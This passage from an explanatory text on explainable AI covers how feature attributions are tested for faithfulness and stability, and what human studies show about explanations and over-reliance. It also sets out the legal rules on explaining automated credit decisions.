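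Features can also be narrower than their labels. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve, so the label "say *during*" would have been too broad for any one feature. Larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that change when training is repeated with a different random seed. Two analysts could therefore explain the same output of the same model with different components.

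Comparing models is even harder. Filter 1,000 in one network has no counterpart in another, and two dictionaries may contain different features. An analyst can match features that respond to the same texts, but the matches are approximate and some features will have no match. Concept directions are easier to compare because the same labelled pictures can define "stove" in both networks, although each direction may also capture other things that often appear with stoves.

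## Testing whether an explanation is right

An analyst can't check an attribution the way they can check a prediction against the true label, because nobody knows how much each component of a large network contributed to its output. Researchers therefore test an explanation indirectly, by working out what should happen if it is faithful and checking whether that happens. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work, so an analyst can stop at the first serious failure.

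### Repeat the calculation

The analyst first reruns the method with different random seeds, for example when choosing the components. Other tests are worthwhile only once the signs and order of the leading attributions stay the same across runs.

A stricter version also changes the input slightly. Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the explanation of the input and the explanation of any other input within a chosen radius of it.

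Stable explanations can still be wrong. TreeSHAP uses no random masks, so it gives the same result on every rerun, and a method that gave every component zero would pass both versions of the test. Max-sensitivity also rates explanations with smaller attributions as more stable, because halving all the attributions halves the measure. Instability is not always a fault, either. If the input lies next to a cut-off in a decision tree, a small change can make the output jump, and a faithful explanation has to change abruptly with it.

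### Check the fit on new masks

A local surrogate predicts the model's output for every mask, so the analyst can test it by drawing new masks, querying the model and calculating R². The masks used in the fit won't do, because a formula with many adjustable numbers can match them by luck. If an ordinary regression fits 20 attributions and a constant to 25 outputs that are pure noise, R² on those 25 averages 0.83, although the formula is useless for any other mask.

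A low R² doesn't prove the attributions wrong. For "acting not good", LIME with a very wide kernel and the Shapley values give the same three attributions, but the formula's R² over the eight texts depends on the constant. It is 0.67 with LIME's constant of 1.25 and 0.44 with the constant of 0 that the Shapley values require. The low figure is a sign of interactions, which the analyst should look for before discarding the explanation.

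A high R² can also mislead, because it measures fit only on masked inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP query. An explanation of such a model could fit new masks very well without revealing the discrimination.

### Delete and insert components

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the top-ranked components change the output more than components taken in random order do. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are related measures that need only one cut-off. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the top components are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those components remain.

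These tests use only the order of the attributions, so attributions of 10, 2 and 1 score the same as 3, 2 and 1. They also cover few combinations of components. With 20 components there are more than a million combinations, and a deletion curve includes only 21 of them. The output may also fall because the damaged input is unlike the model's training data, rather than because the removed part mattered.

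The replacement for removed components can decide which method wins. The credit model from the section on gradients adds 0.01 points for each euro of monthly income and subtracts 5 for each loan. The applicant earns 3,000 euros and has two loans. Suppose one method replaces an absent column with zero, while another uses the average applicant, who earns 2,800 euros and has one loan:

| Replacement used by the method | Income | Loans |
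|---|---|---|
| Zero | +30 | −10 |
| Average applicant | +2 | −5 |

A deletion test first removes the column with the largest absolute attribution. That column is income for the first method and loans for the second. If the test fills gaps with zero, as the first method does, removing income moves the score by 30 points and removing loans moves it by 10. If the test fills gaps with averages, as the second method does, removing income moves the score by 2 points and removing loans moves it by 5. Each method does better on the test that shares its removal rule, although both calculated their attributions correctly.

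### Measure the infidelity

Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Sarpong and Commey give the formula:

INFD = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here *I* is a random change to the input and E is the average over such changes. When the input is a mask, *I* marks the removed components with ones. *I*·φ is then the sum of their attributions, and the formula compares this sum with the actual fall in the output. In the running example, the result depends on which removals the analyst includes:

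| Explanation | not | good | acting | Infidelity, removing one word | Infidelity, removing any one to three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | −7 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Shapley values | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Lowest possible in the last column | −4.63 | +0.88 | −0.13 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

One-at-a-time removal has a perfect score when the test removes single words and the worst score when it removes any combination. The explanation in the bottom row is a least-squares fit to the same seven removals that the test uses, so it must have the lowest infidelity in the last column. It still gives "acting" a negative attribution, although adding "acting" never lowers the score of any text in the example. An explanation can therefore have low infidelity and still give a word's attribution the wrong sign.

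### Randomise the model's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2018. It replaces the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. A second version trains the network on shuffled labels.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in the original study fully passed. But Sarpong and Commey's table lists several methods as passing, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two variants of the gradient, as failing. The results may differ partly because people compare the heatmaps in different ways. For some methods, the heatmaps from the trained and randomised networks looked alike but differed on a numerical measure.

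A method can fail the test for reasons unrelated to the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks. This could happen with handwritten digits. Gradient × input gives zero to every black pixel, whatever the weights, so its heatmap of a white digit on a black background always has the shape of the digit.

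Passing the test means little on its own, because random numbers would also change every time. The test is most useful for methods that use the model's internals. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so their explanations will normally change when the outputs do.

### Remove components and retrain

A network may fail on a picture with missing pixels only because it has never seen one. To deal with this, the analyst can use Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) test, which involves ranking the pixels in every picture in the dataset with the explanation method, removing the top-ranked share from each, training a new network on the altered pictures and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy falls much further than after removing the same share at random, the method has found information that matters for the task.

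Removing a feature and training a new model tests whether the remaining features can replace it, not whether the original model used it. Suppose a model relies only on income, and tax is a fixed share of income. A faithful explanation ranks income first. But when the analyst removes income, the new model learns from tax instead and loses no accuracy, so the faithful explanation looks wrong.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that repeated retraining takes an enormous amount of computation and that the test cannot show whether an individual explanation is right. A bank could use the test to choose an explanation method, but not to check the explanation it gives a particular rejected applicant.

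### Plant a shortcut

Analysts come closest to knowing the correct explanation when they plant a fault in the model. In a procedure that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text, the analyst adds a meaningless word to the training examples of one class, trains a model, verifies that the model relies on the word, and checks whether the explanations rank it near the top.

It is important to verify that the model uses the planted word, because a model may ignore it, and then an explanation that ranks it low is correct. In the experiment with the blue square on airplane pictures, the sharp fall in accuracy showed that the model relied on the square. As a control, the analyst should also explain a second model trained without the shortcut. Otherwise, a method that always ranks rare words highly would pass the test.

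Finding a planted fault shows that the method can find this kind of fault in this kind of model. A single odd word is easy to find, but the same method might miss a tint across the whole picture or two words that matter only together, so the planted fault should resemble the one the analyst suspects. The tester also knows what to look for, unlike a real investigator. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) list the belief that explanations can reliably identify spurious correlations among the common misinterpretations.

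### Agreement with people is something else

Another group of tests compares explanations with human judgement. For images, an analyst can check whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box someone drew around the object. For text, they can measure how many of the highlighted words people also marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey call this agreement plausibility and warn against confusing it with faithfulness. In the parachute photograph, the network relied on the sky, so a faithful explanation would highlight the sky and fail the box test.

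On ERASER, a collection of text tasks with human annotations, explanation methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often miss the words that people marked. This could mean that the explanations are poor or that the models use different words than people do.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández validated their deletion-based score against human judgement. They compared explanations of film reviews with AFINN, a list of words with sentiment ratings, and explanations of photographs with regions that people had marked. Explanations with higher scores agreed more closely with these human judgements. This supports the score if the networks judge sentiment by roughly the same words as people do, which is plausible for film reviews. But if a model has a hidden fault, the explanation that agrees best with people may be the least faithful.

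### Tests that disagree with one another

If all these tests measured the same thing, they would rank explanations similarly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using 10,000 small pictures and one image network with 86% accuracy. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

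One test removed the most relevant pixels first, and another removed the least relevant first. A third removed single pixels and correlated the changes in output with the attributions. The researchers replaced the removed pixels with the average colour or with random colours.

When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input performed best with average colours as replacements, and SHAP performed best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was among the best methods and gradient × input was the worst. The edge detector probably did well because it gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information.

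The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Krippendorff's α measures how well the rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. It never exceeded 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. Scores on the single-pixel test correlated weakly (between 0 and 0.34) with scores from removing the most relevant pixels first, and slightly negatively with scores from removing the least relevant first. Tomsett and colleagues present these results to show that such tests can be unreliable, and don't claim that the results hold for every network.

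Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested a much wider range of cases. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on each of 32 datasets, then explained up to five cases per class that all three models had classified correctly and up to five that all three had got wrong. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one column at a time with its average. The researchers grouped the results by how accurate the models were. For the correctly classified cases, the group averages fell in these ranges:

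| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 | Higher |
| Selectivity (a deletion test) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 | Lower |
| Average sensitivity | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 | Lower |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 | Lower |

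Feature ablation seems by far the most faithful method on the first measure but no better than the others on the second. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this is because the faithfulness estimate removes features and compares the changes in output with the attributions, and feature ablation computes its attributions in much the same way. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the credit example.

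LIME is generally the most stable method and the least faithful on the first measure. Both results may come from its settings, a narrow kernel and ridge regression, which together can shrink every attribution towards zero. Small attributions change little. KernelSHAP's instability may also be partly due to its use of 200 masks, because the datasets had about 93 columns on average and one had 1,776.

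A fifth measure, complexity, is the entropy of the attributions, which is low when a few columns receive most of the total. In one group, it averaged 2.57 for feature ablation and 5.22 for KernelSHAP, equivalent to about 13 and 185 equally important columns. Complexity rose with the number of columns in the dataset (correlation 0.71), so comparing its values across datasets is of little use for judging the methods.

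Among the most accurate models, LIME's mean score is 0.344 for maximum sensitivity and 0.374 for average sensitivity. A maximum cannot be smaller than the average of the same values, so the two measures must use different samples or scaling.

### Is the explanation at fault, or the model?

Suppose LIME gives a bird's body the largest attribution, but the network still classifies the image as "bird" after an analyst blacks out the body. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues that the explanation may still be right, because the network may be making a wrong prediction with high confidence on an input unlike any in its training data.

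He finds the same difficulty in most kinds of test. After retraining, the new model may differ from the one the analyst wanted to explain. With artificial data, the model may not have learned the pattern that generated the labels. A randomised network may still carry useful information. People may fail to predict a model's output from its explanation because they know too little about the task.

The analyst can solve part of the problem by stating the removal rule. An attribution describes the model's outputs on masked inputs, even when those outputs are unreasonable. If LIME and the test both use black patches, a large gap between the attribution and the measured effect means the additive explanation has failed, perhaps because other regions compensate for the missing one. If the test uses a different replacement, the gap may mean only that the attribution and the test describe different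 value functions. A careful analyst therefore tests with the method's own rule to check the calculation, and with another rule to check how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test methods on models whose workings are already known. In a logistic regression, each column contributes its weight times its value to the log-odds, and he takes these products as the correct answer. This approach doesn't depend on how the model behaves on strange inputs. He concedes that a method may succeed on such simple models and still fail on a complex one.

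Even here, the answer key depends on the chosen baseline. In the credit model, multiplying weight by value gives contributions of +30 and −10 relative to zero. A method that compares the applicant with the average would correctly report +2 and −5 but fail the test.

### Why some questions have no answer in the attributions

Even better tests cannot remove every doubt. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the attributions to add up, and linearity is the Shapley axiom of that name.

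A model with one column is enough to show the idea. The column can take the values 1 to 5, all equally common, and the person to be explained has a 3:

| Value of the column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B both give this person a 4 and have an average output of 2. A complete method that uses this average as its reference must therefore give the column +2 in both cases. Suppose the person asks whether the output would rise if her value went from 3 to 4. It would for A but not for B. If an analyst who sees only the +2 says yes with probability *p*, he is right about A with probability *p* and about B with probability 1 − *p*. These always add up to 1, so across the two models he does no better than by tossing a coin.

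The argument works only if the model can be changed away from the person's own value without changing the average. The model class must therefore contain both versions, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and the reference must include values outside the range the question is about. If the analyst knows that the output never falls as the column rises, both A and B are impossible and the argument fails.

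The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail to beat guessing, not that they always do. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The attribution of +2 is correct as a measure of how the output differs from the average, but it doesn't determine what a small change would do.

The person can get her answer by changing the 3 to a 4 and querying the model once more. Questions about a whole neighbourhood of inputs need more queries. For example, trying every combination of two values for each of ten features takes 1,024 queries. That is a lot for a large language model and very little for most models of tabular data.

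*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, complete and stable across retraining. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If income and tax carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that uses income and the next a model that uses tax. A faithful ranking then changes from run to run, a fixed one is wrong for at least one model, and one that leaves the two features tied is incomplete. The conflict does not arise for a single model that is never retrained.

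### Narrower questions

Because of difficulties like these, Bordt and colleagues want researchers to state which question each explanation answers. They regard an explanation as a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function. Nobody would hold a contest between the mean and the median as summaries of incomes, because people know what each one measures. Similarly, a benchmark can show how an attribution method behaves but not what its numbers mean. An anchor, by contrast, does answer a definite question. Where a direct measure exists, as it does for fairness, Bordt and colleagues recommend using it instead of inferring the answer from attributions.

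*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a narrow enough question can have a provable answer. Many scientists average the absolute SHAP values of a column over their data and drop the column if the result is small. The paper gives an example where this goes wrong. The data points form a ring, and the model's output clearly depends on both columns, but the first column's SHAP value is zero at every point. This happens because the interventional rule evaluates the model at points outside the ring, where the researchers chose the outputs so that all the effects cancel.

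The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP and averaging the absolute values of each column's scores. If a column's average is small, dropping that column provably has little effect on the predictions. This holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly.

Shuffling creates impossible people as well as realistic ones, so a column may get a large average because it matters for combinations that never occur. The test can justify dropping a column, but it cannot prove that real predictions need it.

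### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using attributions should report. They offer the list as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. As a working procedure, it runs as follows:

1. Name the model, its training data, the input and the exact number to be explained, such as the log-odds of one class.
2. List the components, and say whether the display shows signs, absolute values or smoothed values.
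3. State the reference input, or the records that supply reference values and how many there are.
4. State the removal rule.
5. Say how the method chose its masks, or which path and how many steps it used.
6. Say which properties the method guarantees, for example whether the attributions add up.
7. Report the number of queries, the random seeds and the variation between runs.
8. Randomise the model's weights or its training labels, and report whether the explanation changed.
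9. Report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The software package Quantus computes many of them.
10. Name the known weaknesses that apply, such as correlated columns.

Items 1 to 4 belong before the calculation because an analyst who has seen the results may be tempted to choose the reference that gives the most convenient ones.

The tenth item is the easiest to treat as a formality, but the ninth also needs care. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the list with a model that predicts the probability of default from 14 columns, and they report an infidelity of 0.012. This error is larger than it looks, because infidelity is a squared error. Its square root is about 0.11, so the explanation's predictions of how the output changes are typically off by about 11 percentage points.

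## What people do with these explanations

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model. To find out whether an explanation helps its readers, researchers measure how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people when they introduced LIME. In the best-known one, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

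They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
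| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In the second experiment, crowd workers compared two classifiers that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One scored 94.0% on test messages from the same source but only 57.3% on pages from religious and atheist websites. The other, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. After seeing explanations for up to six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, most workers chose the second classifier, even though its test accuracy was lower.

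In the third experiment, crowd workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each produced a retrained classifier, five new people worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words, and accuracy on the websites rose.

These designs made the task easy. The faults were obvious once someone pointed them out, since nobody needs training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The students in the husky experiment judged the same pictures twice, and no control group took a second look without explanations. They also never saw a good classifier, so the result doesn't show whether explanations lower trust in bad models or in any model. Most importantly, the participants judged a whole model, whereas a doctor or loan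 officer usually has a fairly good model and has to decide whether one prediction is wrong. That prediction can be wrong even if it rests on sensible features.

### Do people make better decisions?

Few researchers test their explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found 128 with any kind of human study, or 0.7%. They searched for terms that suggest human involvement, so they may have missed some studies, but the share would still be small if they had missed several times as many as they found.

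The most direct summary of existing studies is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no help, but this comparison combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. Compared with advice alone, explained advice produced a small additional gain, based on data from 7,706 participants. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals, which show what change would alter the prediction) made no significant difference.

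*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, however, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), a finding that Vaccaro and colleagues call exploratory. This doesn't contradict Haag, because the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may differ in other ways. An explanation from a generative model can also be any text about its answer, rather than a division of the output among components.

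Feedback may matter more than the explanation itself. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's group. They again compared the combination with the better of the human and the AI:

| Participants received | Effect sizes | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
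|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, but not the right answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, and the right answer after each case | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

People who learn the right answers can plausibly work out which explanations accompany good advice. However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the evidence is correlational, and the interval in the second row includes zero. Such feedback is also hard to provide. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

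### Following advice more, without judging it better

An explanation can make people more accurate just by persuading them to agree with a model that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested more detailed displays of AI advice, including explanations in words and advice split into parts. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

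The researchers plotted how often people accepted right advice against how often they overrode wrong advice. If people had simply agreed more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, the conditions would have fallen along a line with a slope of −1. The actual slope was −0.88. Suppose people accept 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 8.8 points more of the wrong advice. If the AI is right three quarters of the time, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8 = 5.3 points. If it is right only half the time, the same change adds 0.6 points. A study with an accurate AI can therefore show a clear benefit even if nobody has become better at spotting errors.

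Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found two opposing effects of explanations in an experiment on estimating prices. Some of the 200 participants saw how individual features had affected the AI's recommendation. This greater transparency was directly associated with people abandoning a correct judgment for wrong advice less often. But it also increased their trust in the AI's competence and their tendency to hold it responsible for the decision, and both were associated with people making this mistake more often. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, which weakens the evidence for these two indirect effects.

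*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that better perceived understanding and higher trust partly explained why people relied too much on the AI. Participants who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered performed better with the AI. Asking people only whether an explanation was clear or useful would not distinguish perceived understanding from actual understanding.

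Experts over-rely on AI less than non-experts do, but they still do it often. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label, over-reliance on wrong labels was 66.0% among tutors and 75.5% among crowd workers. Highlighting passages in the text, the display closest to a list of important components, had no notable effect on over-reliance.

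### When an explanation adds something

Whether an explanation helps depends partly on what its reader already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. All three types of explanation improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They made little difference to decisions about sentiment, because they contained little useful information that participants lacked. Most people can see that "acting not good" is criticism without knowing the attribution of "not", but few know which words are typical of fake reviews. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed.

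Results for doctors are mixed but more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, while four studies found no change. Counting studies ignores their size and quality. Some of the improvement also comes from the AI's diagnosis rather than the explanation. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heatmaps, but we can't tell from that increase how much the heatmaps added.

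People may also want an explanation to help them predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which someone predicts the output from the input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict how the output will change when the input does. Counterfactual simulation is a better test of understanding, because an explanation can easily reveal the output it explains. Attributions have done worse here than other explanations. In the 2018 study, the 26 students predicted more accurately with anchors than with LIME, though on fewer cases.

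*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites comparisons in which a language model's own written reasoning helped predict its behaviour substantially more than attributions put into words did. Researchers increasingly use another language model as the predictor, but the same paper warns that this predictor can make its prediction without using the explanation. When that happens, a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation was informative.

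### Language models as writers and judges

A list such as "last week: +0.23, week of the year: −0.15" means little to most householders, so several groups now use language models to turn attributions into prose. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Each model wrote some with SHAP or LIME values and others from only the forecast and its context. One of these models and GPT-4 then rated the texts from 1 to 5. The average was 4.28 with either kind of attribution and 4.24 without. Attributions improved only the rating for relevance to experts, from 3.78 to about 3.95. A language model can evidently write a convincing account of a forecast without information about how the forecasting model made it.

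Their follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such prose helps with five tasks, using 60 forecasts and 2,730 judgments. The prose did not improve accuracy on any task. A control experiment suggested that text raised confidence regardless of its content. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the prose made unreliable forecasts harder to detect because it offered reasons for the anomalies.

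The readers in this study were language models standing in for people, so the results are more a warning than a measurement of human behaviour. One task was also a poor test. The readers had to place the size of each forecast's error in one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with attributions and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. Always choosing the range that contained 29 of the 60 errors would have been right 48% of the time.

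Language models can also rate explanations in place of people, but their ratings need careful interpretation. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people on eight qualities, such as clarity and usefulness for action. Across 32 average ratings, the rank correlation was 0.693. Some of this agreement probably arises because both the model and people rate clarity higher than usefulness for action, which is little evidence of which explanation is better. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from −0.89 to 1, but each was calculated from only four explanations.

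The language model's ratings of faithfulness were almost unrelated to the results of a test that removed the most important features (−0.127). They were much more closely related to the stability of the explanations (up to 0.749). A language model given only an explanation and a description of the model being explained cannot check whether the explanation is right, so its rating cannot replace a test on the explained model itself.

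### Presenting a result

A good display starts from the reference point, shows what each component added or subtracted, and ends at the prediction. For the credit model, with the average applicant as the reference, it could look like this:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Average applicant (2,800 euros a month, one loan) | 23 |
| Income of 3,000 euros | +2 |
| Two loans | −5 |
| This applicant | 20 |

A waterfall plot shows the same information as bars, each starting where the last one ended. The reader also needs to know the reference and the scale. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose attributions add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which makes the predicted risk of heart disease about 36% lower than average. Both figures are correct, since the average risk is about 53% and the patient's is about 34%, but a reader could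 take "36% lower" to mean 36 percentage points. The simplest remedy is to print both risks.

No study has settled how many components to show. Four to six is reasonable for most readers, with one more bar for everything else so that the total still matches. If that last bar is large, readers should be told in the text that the prediction depends on many small contributions. Colours for positive and negative effects need a label that names the outcome, because "positive" can mean a higher risk of disease.

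Showing several kinds of explanation at once increased mental effort in some studies, according to *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review. The heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP bar charts by default, with counterfactuals available on request for doubtful or high-stakes cases. They found anchors clear but too narrow. This was a small study of preferences, but it suggests that it is sensible to show a short chart first and give details on request.

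If the method samples its masks, the display should include the sampling uncertainty, for example as a standard error beside each attribution. This error doesn't account for the choice of reference, which can change the numbers far more, as the credit model's +30 and −10 relative to zero show. A second chart with another reasonable reference is therefore often more informative than a narrow error bar.

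Every display also needs a warning that attributions don't show what causes outcomes in the world. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively. An accurate attribution would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor who read this as a fact about asthma might withhold the treatment that had made the risk lower.

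Attributions also aren't advice on what to change. In the table above, income contributes +2, but the applicant can't infer from this that earning another 300 euros would add 3 points. To give advice, an organisation should change the input, run the model again and check that the change is possible for that person.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not just cite its internal standards or a failing score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

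Signed attributions suit this rule fairly well. For choosing the reasons in a scoring system, the commentary accepts as a reference point either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the choice can change the notice. Compared with the average applicant, only the two loans count against the applicant in the table. If applicants at or just above the pass mark earn 3,300 euros on average and have one loan, income contributes −3 and becomes a second reason. The lender still has to translate columns into understandable reasons and use a removal rule that cannot assign a contribution to a column the model never received.

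In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that European data protection law entitled a customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data in an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because of that assessment. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be a sufficient explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

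A list of attributions alone probably falls short of this, because it shows which data mattered relative to a reference but not how the assessment worked or what would have changed the result. A short description of the procedure, the main attributions and one or two recalculated examples would come much closer. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

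Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 relies on those rules' definition of high-risk systems, so any amended dates may affect when people can invoke it.

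Attributions can supply part of such an explanation, but they describe only the model's output. If a loan officer saw a score of 20, read the applicant's file and then refused the loan, the explanation must also cover how much weight the officer gave the score and what else led to the refusal.
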